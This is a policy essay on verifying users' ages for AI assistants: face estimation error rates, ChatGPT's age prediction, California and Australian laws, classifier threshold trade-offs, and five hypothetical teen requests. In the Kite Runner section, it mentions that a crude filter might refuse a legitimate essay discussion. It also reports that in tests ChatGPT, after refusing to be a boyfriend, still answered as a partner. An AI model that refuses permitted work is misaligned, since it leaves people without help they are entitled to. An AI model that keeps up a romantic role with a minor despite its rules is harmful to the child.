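The cheapest method is to ask for a date of birth when someone signs up. This collects little personal data and excludes nobody, but a child can type a false year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators, says this method "provides no real verification". A stated age is still useful when someone claims to be a minor, because few adults claim to be 15 and a company can therefore believe nearly everyone who says they are under 18.

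Age verification uses a document or an official record. Typically, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and checks that the document looks genuine. The software then compares the photo on the document with a live selfie, so that a child can't use an older sibling's licence. This is the most accurate method for users near 18, because it provides a date of birth rather than an estimate.

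Checking identity documents also intrudes the most on privacy and excludes the most people. The committee warned in its analysis that people might have to send identity documents to dozens of companies, and that many adolescents have no suitable document. With ChatGPT, lacking a document is mainly a problem for adults, because nobody has to prove their age to use the teenagers' version, but an adult without a passport or licence may find it harder to leave that version.

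### Estimating age from a face

Developers build age estimation systems by training a model on photographs of people of known age. The model then estimates a person's age from a selfie, and the service compares the estimate with a threshold. This doesn't require identifying the person, and the service can delete the photo immediately.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation models on official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), with results updated to August 2025, compared 33 algorithms. On immigration office photos of 18-to-24-year-olds, the best algorithm was wrong by 2.2 years on average and the worst by 5.9.

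With errors of that size, a service needs to set its age threshold above 18 to keep minors out. Under a policy called Challenge-25, anyone the software estimates to be under 25 must prove their age in another way. The best algorithm wrongly estimated 1.9% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over, and the worst did so for 52%.

The buffer also stops nearly all of the youngest adults. One of the most accurate algorithms, from the company Regula, judged 4% of 18-year-olds and 12% of 20-year-olds to be 25 or over, so most college students would need a second check. Raising Regula's threshold from 22 to 31 cut the share of minors who passed from 2.1% to 0.1%, in an average that gave less weight to younger children. The share of adults aged 18 to 71 who would have to prove their age rose from 7% to 26%.

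Errors also differ by sex and by ethnicity, which NIST approximated using region of birth. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom two of the algorithms estimated to be 25 or older.

| 17-year-olds born in | Regula | Yoti (latest version tested) |
|---|---|---|
| East Africa, girls | 7% | 11% |
| East Asia, girls | 1.3% | 12% |
| Eastern Europe, girls | 2% | 5% |
| East Africa, boys | 0.3% | 1.2% |
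| East Asia, boys | 0.2% | 2% |
| Eastern Europe, boys | 0% | 0.6% |

Some of these figures have margins of error of two or three percentage points, but most of the algorithms were more likely to mistake girls for adults than they were to mistake boys for adults. One exception, from the company Neurotechnology, judged 76% of the East African boys to be 25 or over, about twice the rate for East African girls. A company therefore can't assume that a product with a good average result works equally well for all of its users.

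Results may be worse outside the laboratory. NIST used no selfies taken in dim bedrooms and did not test what happens when people try to fool the software. It did test daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina. Even the steadiest algorithm's estimate of his age changed by nearly a year, on average, between consecutive days, so someone close to the threshold could pass one day and fail the next.

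Age estimation is still improving. In NIST's May 2026 update, the lowest false positive rate under Challenge-25 was 1.7%, and the gaps between demographic groups were narrowing among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

Australia's government funded a broader trial in 2025, before its limit on social media took effect. The trial covered more than 60 tools from 48 vendors, and its report concluded that age assurance can be private, efficient and effective. About 8.5% of 16-year-olds in the tests failed a check they should have passed, according to Particle.news' *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban*. Biometric Update quotes the trial's warning of a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of any age limit. For a limit of 18, that zone includes many of the teenagers and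 young adults the limit is meant to separate.

The Age Assurance Technology Trial's main report, *Part A*, says that systems performed "broadly consistently" across demographic groups. *Part D*, the volume on age estimation, found some systems less accurate for non-white users, older adults, and women and girls near an age threshold. Both can be true, because an average over all ages hides errors that occur mostly near the threshold.

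### Predicting age from the use of an account

ChatGPT relies first on age prediction. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Its prediction can override the date of birth the user gave. The system repeats the prediction over time, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may suddenly get the version for teenagers.

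OpenAI then emails the user, who can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it. The Age Assurance Technology Trial recommended much the same sequence, in which a service first infers age from behaviour, estimates it from a face if the result is uncertain, and asks for documents only as a last resort.

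Age prediction requires nothing from most users, so it excludes fewer people than any other method except asking users their age. But to use topics as a signal, the system has to analyse what people talk about. Some adults might rather show a driving licence than have software draw conclusions from their questions. OpenAI lets some users, but not all, avoid prediction by verifying their age. Adults whom an updated prediction has moved to the teenagers' version can verify at any time.

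OpenAI says its system for identifying minors is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. The best public figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Engadget says around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

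That figure may be out of date, and judging the system also requires knowing the share of adults it wrongly puts in teen mode, which OpenAI has not made public. A company could miss no minors by treating every user as one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults wrongly put in teen mode, some of whom thought that proving their age would invade their privacy, but these complaints don't show how often the error happens. Researchers could estimate both rates by recruiting volunteers of known age, since ChatGPT's settings show each user which age category the account is in.

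### California's age signals

California's Digital Age Assurance Act moves the question of age from each app to the phone or computer. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and signed an amendment on 10 September 2026, the same day as SB 1119. The amended text, on GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), sets out a procedure that begins on 1 January 2027:

1. When an adult sets up a device, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user.
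2. The system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

Device makers have until July 2027 to offer a way to enter an age on devices set up before that year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

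The signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered. Parents have less reason than children to give a false age, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check, and a sixteen-year-old who sets up his own laptop could enter any birth date. The signal also describes the device's main user, so a girl who borrows her mother's tablet will look like an adult. An earlier draft covered browsers and websites, but the legislature dropped that part, which relieved EFF, the digital rights group that tested school filters in 2003. A teenager who has only ever used ChatGPT in a browser may therefore send no signal.

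The Act does much better on privacy. Apps receive an age bracket instead of a birth date, nobody uploads a document or a photo of their face, and developers may not share the age signal for other purposes. EFF still warns that the framework could in practice lead to more identity checks and face scans.

A clause on conflicting evidence is one reason to expect more age checks. If a developer has "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong, it must use that information over the signal. The statute's examples are ages that an account holder has given the developer, and it doesn't specify whether a statistical prediction counts. Suppose the phone's signal identifies a user as an adult, but OpenAI's model gives an 80% chance that he is 15. OpenAI would have to decide whether that prediction is clear and convincing, and it might prefer to ask him for a selfie to check his age.

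Cheap, reliable age signals could also make it easier to shut minors out. The Motion Picture Association asked the legislature to let developers block downloads by minors instead of complying with the Act. According to the committee's analysis, any developer who wanted to avoid the legal work would then bar minors, "severely limiting their access to valuable content". The final Act has no such exemption, but it doesn't require an app to admit minors once it receives the signal.

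But the brackets would let OpenAI write separate rules for 13-to-15-year-olds and 16-to-17-year-olds without collecting more information about them. That would remove one of the main objections to treating older teenagers more like adults.

### Proofs that reveal only an age bracket

An adult can prove that she is over 18 without showing her passport to every service. A trusted organisation can check it once and put a digitally signed statement on her phone confirming only that she is over 18. When a service asks for proof of age, the phone sends the statement, and the service checks the signature to confirm who issued it. The most private versions use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it.

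Such products already exist. In the Australian trial, Verifymy gave services answers such as "Over 18: Yes", and Yoti offered tokens that people could reuse. Other companies reduced the data that leaves the user's phone. Privately runs its facial age estimation on the device, and Needemand judges from hand movements whether someone is an adult.

A signed statement is as accurate as the original check, as long as the person presenting it is the one who passed. If a phone presents the same statement everywhere, companies can compare records and trace one person across several services. Using a new statement each time prevents this. Exclusion is harder to prevent, because someone without an identity document may be unable to get a statement in the first place.

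### Leaks and promises to delete

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had broken into a contractor's systems and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The contractor had the photos because it reviewed appeals from users who disputed Discord's decision about their age. An adult whom ChatGPT has wrongly placed in its teen mode similarly sends his licence to an outside company, Persona, to prove his age. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Kelley Drye, cites the Discord breach as an example of what can go wrong when each site checks ages for itself.

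Three months earlier, Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, disclosed a leak of about 72,000 images. About 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea was not checking ages, but it asked for the same kind of material and still had the images more than a year after users sent them.

Companies answer that they can delete the data quickly or never receive it. OpenAI says that Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, and that OpenAI gets only a date of birth or an estimated age. If Persona keeps to this, a thief could take about a week's documents instead of several years' worth. That is an improvement, but users cannot confirm the deletion, and the Australian trial warned that some providers may keep data unnecessarily because they expect regulators to want it later. The majority in *Paxton*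 compared online age checks to shops checking identification, but shops don't usually keep a copy.

The safest approach is to collect no documents. Device signals and facial age estimation done on the phone come close to that, but both are less accurate than checking a passport.

### Results from Australia's social media limit

Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the ban and again in March and April 2026. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. In the second survey, 81.5% of the 803 children had still used such a platform in the previous four weeks.

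The 42.1% is a better measure of the age checks than the 81.5% that news reports emphasised, because the rule concerns accounts and children can watch YouTube without one. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Even so, most children who would have had an account before the limit seem to have kept one or opened another. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) attributes this to weak age verification.

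Platforms' failures may be due more to missing age checks than to inaccurate ones. *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (AdNews, 2026) reports a survey by the research company Pureprofile in which only 31% of children had ever undergone a face scan. Close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. Children may exaggerate their success, but a 15-year-old who passes is well inside the grey zone that the trial had described the year before.

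The companies have urged caution about the early figures (iTnews, *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*, 2026). They have an interest in doing so, but three months is a short time to judge a national policy.

Children who lost social media accounts don't appear to have turned to AI instead. eSafety found no statistically significant change in their use of chatbots (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*). Australia's experience may overstate how many teenagers would try to get round a teen mode, because they would gain only the adult version of an assistant they can already use, rather than an account they couldn't otherwise have.

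### What moving the threshold does

Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, and minors hold 10% of them. Its classifier correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, and the service puts everyone flagged in teen mode. Teen mode then contains 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, while 1 million minors are missed. A third of the people in teen mode are adults, even though the classifier is right about 95% of adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. Similarly, most of a school filter's blocks can be mistakes when harmless pages far outnumber harmful ones.

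A classifier of this kind gives each account a score, and the company sets the score at which teen mode applies. The next table shows what happens to the same 100 million accounts as the company lowers that threshold. It assumes that the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Minors found | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults' share of teen mode |
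|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 million | 1.7 million | 17% |
| 90% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| 95% | 500,000 | 9 million | 49% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 24.7 million | 71% |

As a service finds a larger share of minors, it puts more adults in teen mode for each extra minor it finds. Going from 80% to 90% of minors adds about three adults per extra minor. Going from 90% to 95% adds nine, and going from 95% to 99% adds about 39. A better classifier would improve every row, but the number of adults per extra minor would still rise steeply at the highest detection rates.

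How likely an account should be to belong to a minor before a company flags it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If treating a minor as an adult is nine times as harmful as treating an adult as a minor, the company should flag any account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. In general, if the first mistake is *k* times as harmful as the second, it should flag accounts whose chance is above 1/(*k* + 1). A company that flags accounts on slight evidence is therefore judging the first mistake to be much more harmful, even if it has never written that judgment down.

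The table groups all minors together, but errors probably cluster around 18, as they do when software estimates age from faces. If so, many of the minors the classifier misses are 16 or 17, and research on adolescent reasoning suggests that an answer meant for adults would harm them less than it would a thirteen-year-old. OpenAI could show whether ChatGPT's errors follow this pattern by publishing its error rates for each year of age.

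### Who pays for the default

New users are probably more likely to get OpenAI's default, the under-18 rules, because the system has little history from which to estimate their age. Adults who use ChatGPT much as a teenager would, such as a teacher who prepares algebra lessons in the evenings, are probably also more likely to get these rules. People aged 18 and 19 may have the most trouble, because the selfie check that should lift these rules is least reliable at their age.

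Most adults wrongly treated as minors can get this changed by showing an identity document. The exceptions are people who don't have one or have good reason not to hand it over. The default has fairly little downside for the company, which keeps the customer and lowers its legal risk, while the adult has to correct the mistake.

New York's law could enlarge this group, because it also restricts adults who decline an age check. If 40% of the 90 million adults in the example declined the check, 36 million would get the restricted assistant, eight times as many as the classifier flagged by mistake.

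Adults wrongly flagged as minors lose much less if the teen mode limits companion features and little else, so a company with such a mode can accept weaker evidence when it flags accounts.

The 1 million minors the classifier misses get no benefit from the teen mode, however strict it is. Only rules that apply to users of every age, such as the one against giving instructions for suicide, protect them.

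## Questions on which protection and access conflict

Most requests from teenagers are uncontroversial. According to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information or similar purposes. A librarian, a parent and a judge would all approve of a good answer about mitosis, for example. The five hypothetical requests below are harder. In each, the assistant knows the teenager's age.

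### A 15-year-old asks how emergency contraception works

A good answer takes a few sentences. The most common morning-after pill delays the release of an egg, so it can prevent a pregnancy but can't end one. It works better the sooner she takes it, and is labelled for use within three days of sex. Another pill works up to five days after sex but needs a prescription, and a doctor can fit a copper coil within the same five days. If her next period is more than a week late, she should take a pregnancy test.

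OpenAI's published rules for teenagers don't mention contraception or direct the model to withhold any of this. Under the commitment to offline support, the model would also suggest that she talk to a pharmacist or another adult she trusts.

States set their own rules on when minors can consent to medical care without a parent. *Minors' Ability to Consent to Contraception and Abortion Services* (Felix, Sobel and Salganicoff, 2025) counts 24 states, plus the District of Columbia, where any minor can consent to contraceptive care. Another twelve states let some minors consent, nine have no explicit law, and five require a parent's consent. A KFF table from the same month, *Minors' Authority to Consent to Contraceptive Services* (2025), lists only four states that require a parent's consent.

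Even the strictest states exempt products sold without a prescription, including Plan B, the best-known emergency contraceptive pill. A 15-year-old in Texas may need a parent's consent at a clinic, but she can buy Plan B in a shop. Felix and colleagues point out that some shops lock it in a cabinet or keep it behind the pharmacy counter, so a girl might wrongly assume that she needs a prescription. An assistant can tell her that she only has to ask the staff for it.

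If courts treat the answer as speech, no state could lawfully forbid it. In *Carey v. Population Services International* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down New York's bans on advertising non-prescription contraceptives and on selling them to anyone under 16. In December 2024, a federal appeals court let Idaho enforce most of a law against helping minors get abortions without a parent's consent, but kept blocking the part that would have stopped people from giving minors accurate information about abortion.

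New York's twelve-hour limit on an assistant's memory could still slow her down. If she explains her situation on Friday night and comes back on Saturday afternoon to ask about side effects, she will have to explain it again while the three days are running out.

The assistant should give her the full answer. Librarians would answer her without asking why, and the Committee on the Rights of the Child said in 2016 that adolescents should not need anyone else's consent to get information about sexual health. A father who thinks that sex belongs in marriage may object to the facts themselves, but parental authority is the only standard considered here that supports him. He can still tell his daughter what he believes if the assistant answers, whereas a refusal may make her lose a day that she can't get back.

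### A 14-year-old asks about being gay and wants his parents not to know

The boy wants information and secrecy, but the assistant can promise only the information. It can tell him that being gay isn't an illness, that some people are sure at 14 and others aren't, and that he doesn't have to tell anyone before he is ready. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Erznoznik*, a state could not keep this from him solely because legislators thought it unsuitable for the young. Librarians would give him the same answer, and the Convention on the Rights of the Child also supports giving it.

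OpenAI's rule about secrets covers unsafe behaviour. Being gay isn't unsafe, so a model that follows the rule properly should not treat his request as a warning sign. Respecting his wish to wait also doesn't encourage secrecy in the way California and New York forbid, though a nervous operator might still train its model to push him towards his parents.

OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* confirms that parental controls give parents no access to conversations, and OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that teenagers have privacy rights of their own. The assistant still shouldn't promise him secrecy. Before he says more, it should tell him that his mother might pick up his phone, that a linked parent may get an alert if he seems suicidal, and that OpenAI has said it may involve the police in rare cases of acute distress.

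It is uncertain whether a state could make a company tell his parents. In *Sterling v. Borough of Minersville* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a police officer could violate the constitutional right to privacy by threatening to tell an 18-year-old's grandfather that the young man was gay. The young man had killed himself after the threat. Minors have less protection. In *Nguon v. Wolf* (2007), a federal judge in California agreed that a schoolgirl had a privacy interest in keeping her sexuality from her mother, but found that her principal could lawfully reveal it when explaining why the school had disciplined her. Parents could also cite *Mirabelli*, although that ruling concerned what a state itself may hide from them.

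If the boy says that his father hits him, the adults whom the assistant recommends will often have a duty to report it. Every state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse, and some states require everyone to. Legislators wrote these laws for people, and no state appears to have applied them to an AI assistant. Some abortion laws excuse abused girls from involving a parent only if the doctor reports the abuse, and Felix and colleagues warn that this may stop some girls from disclosing it. The assistant should therefore tell the boy that a school counsellor may have to report what he says, and that he can call a helpline first without giving his name.

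When a 14-year-old boy asks an AI assistant about his sexuality, it should answer him, explain the limits on his privacy and let him decide whether to tell his parents. Some parents would say they need to know. Many of them would respond with love, but the assistant can't tell which ones would. It should keep quiet because a disclosure can't be undone, and he can still tell them himself later.

### A 16-year-old in distress asks about methods of self-harm

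Nearly everyone agrees that the assistant should withhold the methods. OpenAI withholds them from adults too, and librarians can accept a rule that applies to all ages. A strict librarian might still point out that a medical textbook on the open shelves contains some of the same information. Under the Convention, a government could defend the restriction as necessary for public health, because the methods would be unsafe for her however they were worded.

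In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's supreme court reviewed the conviction of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. It held that the state could not make it a crime to encourage or advise suicide in general, but could punish someone for assisting a particular person, even if only with words. The strangers were adults, and a state has more power to protect a 16-year-old. Still, a ban on giving her instructions for self-harm is probably easier to defend in court than a ban on "encouraging" self-harm, the word California uses in SB 1119.

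It is harder to decide what the assistant should do after withholding the methods, and doctors have useful experience of this. In their 2022 guidance, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention recommend asking every patient aged 12 or over direct questions about suicide, such as whether she has wished to be dead or is thinking of killing herself now. The doctor should speak to her alone for part of the visit. If she is at risk, they write a safety plan together, listing her warning signs, things that calm her, people she can call and ways to make her home safer.

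People often worry that asking teenagers about suicide could plant the idea. Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested this in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2005, with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned some classes to a survey that included questions about suicide and others to a survey without them. Two days later, 4.7% of the students who had seen the questions reported having had suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before seemed less distressed if their survey had included the questions. A classroom survey differs from a late-night conversation with a chatbot, but the result gives companies little excuse for avoiding the subject.

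An assistant that sends her a phone number and ends the conversation does much less than the doctors recommend. It could ask whether she is thinking of killing herself, since many people who injure themselves don't want to die but some do. It could also ask whether she has already hurt herself, tell her when a wound needs treatment, and help her call or text a crisis line, staying in the conversation while she does. But it shouldn't try to calculate her risk. In 2022 NICE, Britain's health guidance body, advised even clinicians, who can see the patient, not to use scores to predict who will harm themselves again.

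New York's limit on memory, which lacks California's exception for a child's safety, could do harm. Suppose a girl told an assistant last week that she had been cutting herself, and now asks a question that would sound innocent from anyone else. An assistant that remembered the earlier conversation could recognise the danger. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) makes this argument for letting ChatGPT remember teenagers' conversations. OpenAI also gains commercially from memory, but the argument is good.

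The standards conflict over whether to tell her parents, though in an emergency the parents' claim to know is stronger than a librarian's duty of confidentiality. Doctors usually tell a young patient at the start that they will keep most things private, but not a danger to her life. The assistant should do the same, and ask whether home is safe so that OpenAI's reviewers can consider her answer before they send an alert. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, warn that alerts that arrive late or not at all may give parents a false sense of safety. The assistant should encourage her to tell someone tonight rather than rely on an alert.

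### A 17-year-old wants help with a sexually violent passage in a novel her school removed

Suppose again that the novel is *The Kite Runner*. Amir, the narrator, sees an older boy rape his friend Hassan and doesn't intervene. The rest of the plot depends on Amir's guilt, so a student can't write a sensible essay on the novel without discussing the scene.

OpenAI bars graphic sexual content for teenagers and, according to Fox News, also bars violent and sexual roleplay even when it isn't graphic. Her essay requires neither. But Hassan is a child, and OpenAI blocks sexual content involving minors for users of all ages, so a crude classifier might block a request for detail about his rape. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) treats graphic sexual content and roleplay as separate categories, and warns that developers who write imprecise rules may end up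 with "overly broad filtering".

A state could not lawfully order the assistant to refuse, because the discussion is not obscene as to minors. Courts differ on which minors count in that test. Virginia's supreme court held in 1988 that a work keeps its protection if it has serious value for a legitimate minority of normal older adolescents, while Arkansas's supreme court considered harm to the youngest children. The discussion would not be obscene even under the Arkansas approach, because explaining why Amir fails his friend is not meant to arouse anyone. A cautious operator might still block it because of New York's ban on describing sexually explicit conduct.

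The school's decision to remove the novel does not bind OpenAI. A librarian would help the 17-year-old with it, as he would with any other novel. A parent who supported the removal might want the assistant not to discuss it. He can argue about the novel with his daughter, but by 17 she has a strong claim under the Convention on the Rights of the Child to have her own judgement count.

The remaining dispute is about how much detail to give. If she pastes in the passage, she has already read it, so avoiding the rape doesn't protect her. The assistant can name it plainly, discuss what Amir sees and where he looks away, and explain how the scene affects later chapters. If she asks it to rewrite the scene more explicitly, it should refuse, as it would for an adult. It shouldn't assume that she is asking for personal reasons, but if she says that something similar happened to her, it should respond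 to that before helping with the essay.

### A 13-year-old asks the assistant to be her boyfriend

The assistant should refuse to simulate a romance with a minor, and none of the standards offers much support for agreeing. OpenAI, California and New York all forbid it, although a state's ban on romance that isn't sexual might have to survive strict scrutiny. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, Meta said in 2025 that it would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors, and it removed passages from its internal standards that had allowed romantic interactions with children. Refusing is also consistent with librarians' commitment to access to information, because it withholds no facts. Article 12 of the Convention requires adults to listen to a child's wishes, but not to grant them.

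A parent with a linked account may be able to turn off a single ChatGPT setting that limits gore, viral challenges and romantic roleplay. A mother who wants her daughter to be able to read about a war shouldn't have to relax the limits on romance too, although OpenAI's other rules should still stop ChatGPT from playing the daughter's boyfriend.

Refusing the title of boyfriend isn't enough. ChatGPT did so in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests but still answered a jealous question as a partner would. Torney and Radesky also note that teenagers can make ChatGPT's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, which may affect them emotionally even if it says it has no feelings. A teenager may not believe a refusal given in an affectionate tone.

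But a cold refusal would hurt her needlessly. The assistant can say that it is a computer program and can't be anyone's boyfriend, without making her feel silly for asking. Then it can ask what made her think of it. She may have a crush and want to know how to talk to him, or her friends may all be dating. The assistant can help with either. It can also tell a story in which two 13-year-olds hold hands at a fair, as long as it doesn't play one of them.

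### Facts, manner, secrecy and relationship

| Request | OpenAI's teen rules | What a state could require | Librarians | Parental authority | Convention | Conflict over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency contraception, 15 | Answer | No refusal | Answer | Parent decides | Answer | Facts |
| Being gay, in confidence, 14 | Answer; alerts only for danger | No refusal; telling parents is untested | Answer; keep it private | Parent may claim to know | Answer; protect privacy | Secrecy |
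| Self-harm methods, 16 | Withhold; may alert a parent | Ban on instructions | Accept a rule for all ages; wary of alerts | Tell the parent | Withhold; alert if proportionate | Secrecy |
| Passage in a novel, 17 | Discuss without graphic detail | No refusal | Discuss fully | Parent decides | Discuss, given her maturity | Manner |
| Acting as a boyfriend, 13 | Decline | Ban on sexual roleplay; romance less certain | No objection to declining | Most parents would agree | Decline | Relationship, but very little |

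Parental authority causes most of the conflict. Without the column on parental authority, the standards would almost agree on which facts to give, but would still disagree about how graphic an answer should be and when to break a confidence. Parents have their strongest claims in the two rows about secrecy, especially where a life is in danger. Their claim to control facts is weaker, because a parent who said nothing about a subject could then keep a girl from learning about it when she needs to.

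A rule that sorts requests by subject would handle these cases badly. Four of the five touch on sex or sexuality, but the right responses to them include a full answer, an answer with a warning about privacy, a frank literary discussion and a refusal.

### The same question at 13 and at 17

Suppose a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old each tell an AI assistant that they had sex last night and ask how emergency contraception works. OpenAI's principles treat the two alike, and both need the same facts about the pill today.

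The 17-year-old is above the age of consent in most states. She may mainly want to know what the pill costs and whether it will make her feel sick. If the assistant asks who her partner was and whether he forced her, she may close the app and look elsewhere.

The 13-year-old is below the age of consent in every state, although some states make exceptions for partners close in age. After telling her about the pill, the assistant also needs to ask gently whether anyone pressured her and whether the other person is much older. It should explain that a nurse or doctor can help, but may have to report what happened if someone has abused her.

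State legislatures already treat minors differently by age. The Guttmacher Institute's *Minors’ Access to Contraceptive Services* shows that, as of April 2026, minors can consent to contraception from age 12 in Delaware, 14 in Hawaii and 16 in Rhode Island. In a statement that OpenAI published with its principles, the APA's chief executive asked developers to "take a more protective approach for younger users".

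For this question, protecting the younger girl means giving her more help than the older girl and at least as many facts. If OpenAI gave both girls the same answer, it would either question the 17-year-old as if she were a victim or leave the 13-year-old alone with someone who may be abusing her. Answers about the novel would instead need to differ in detail. A 13-year-old could learn that Hassan was raped and why it matters without the close reading that a 17-year-old needs for her essay.
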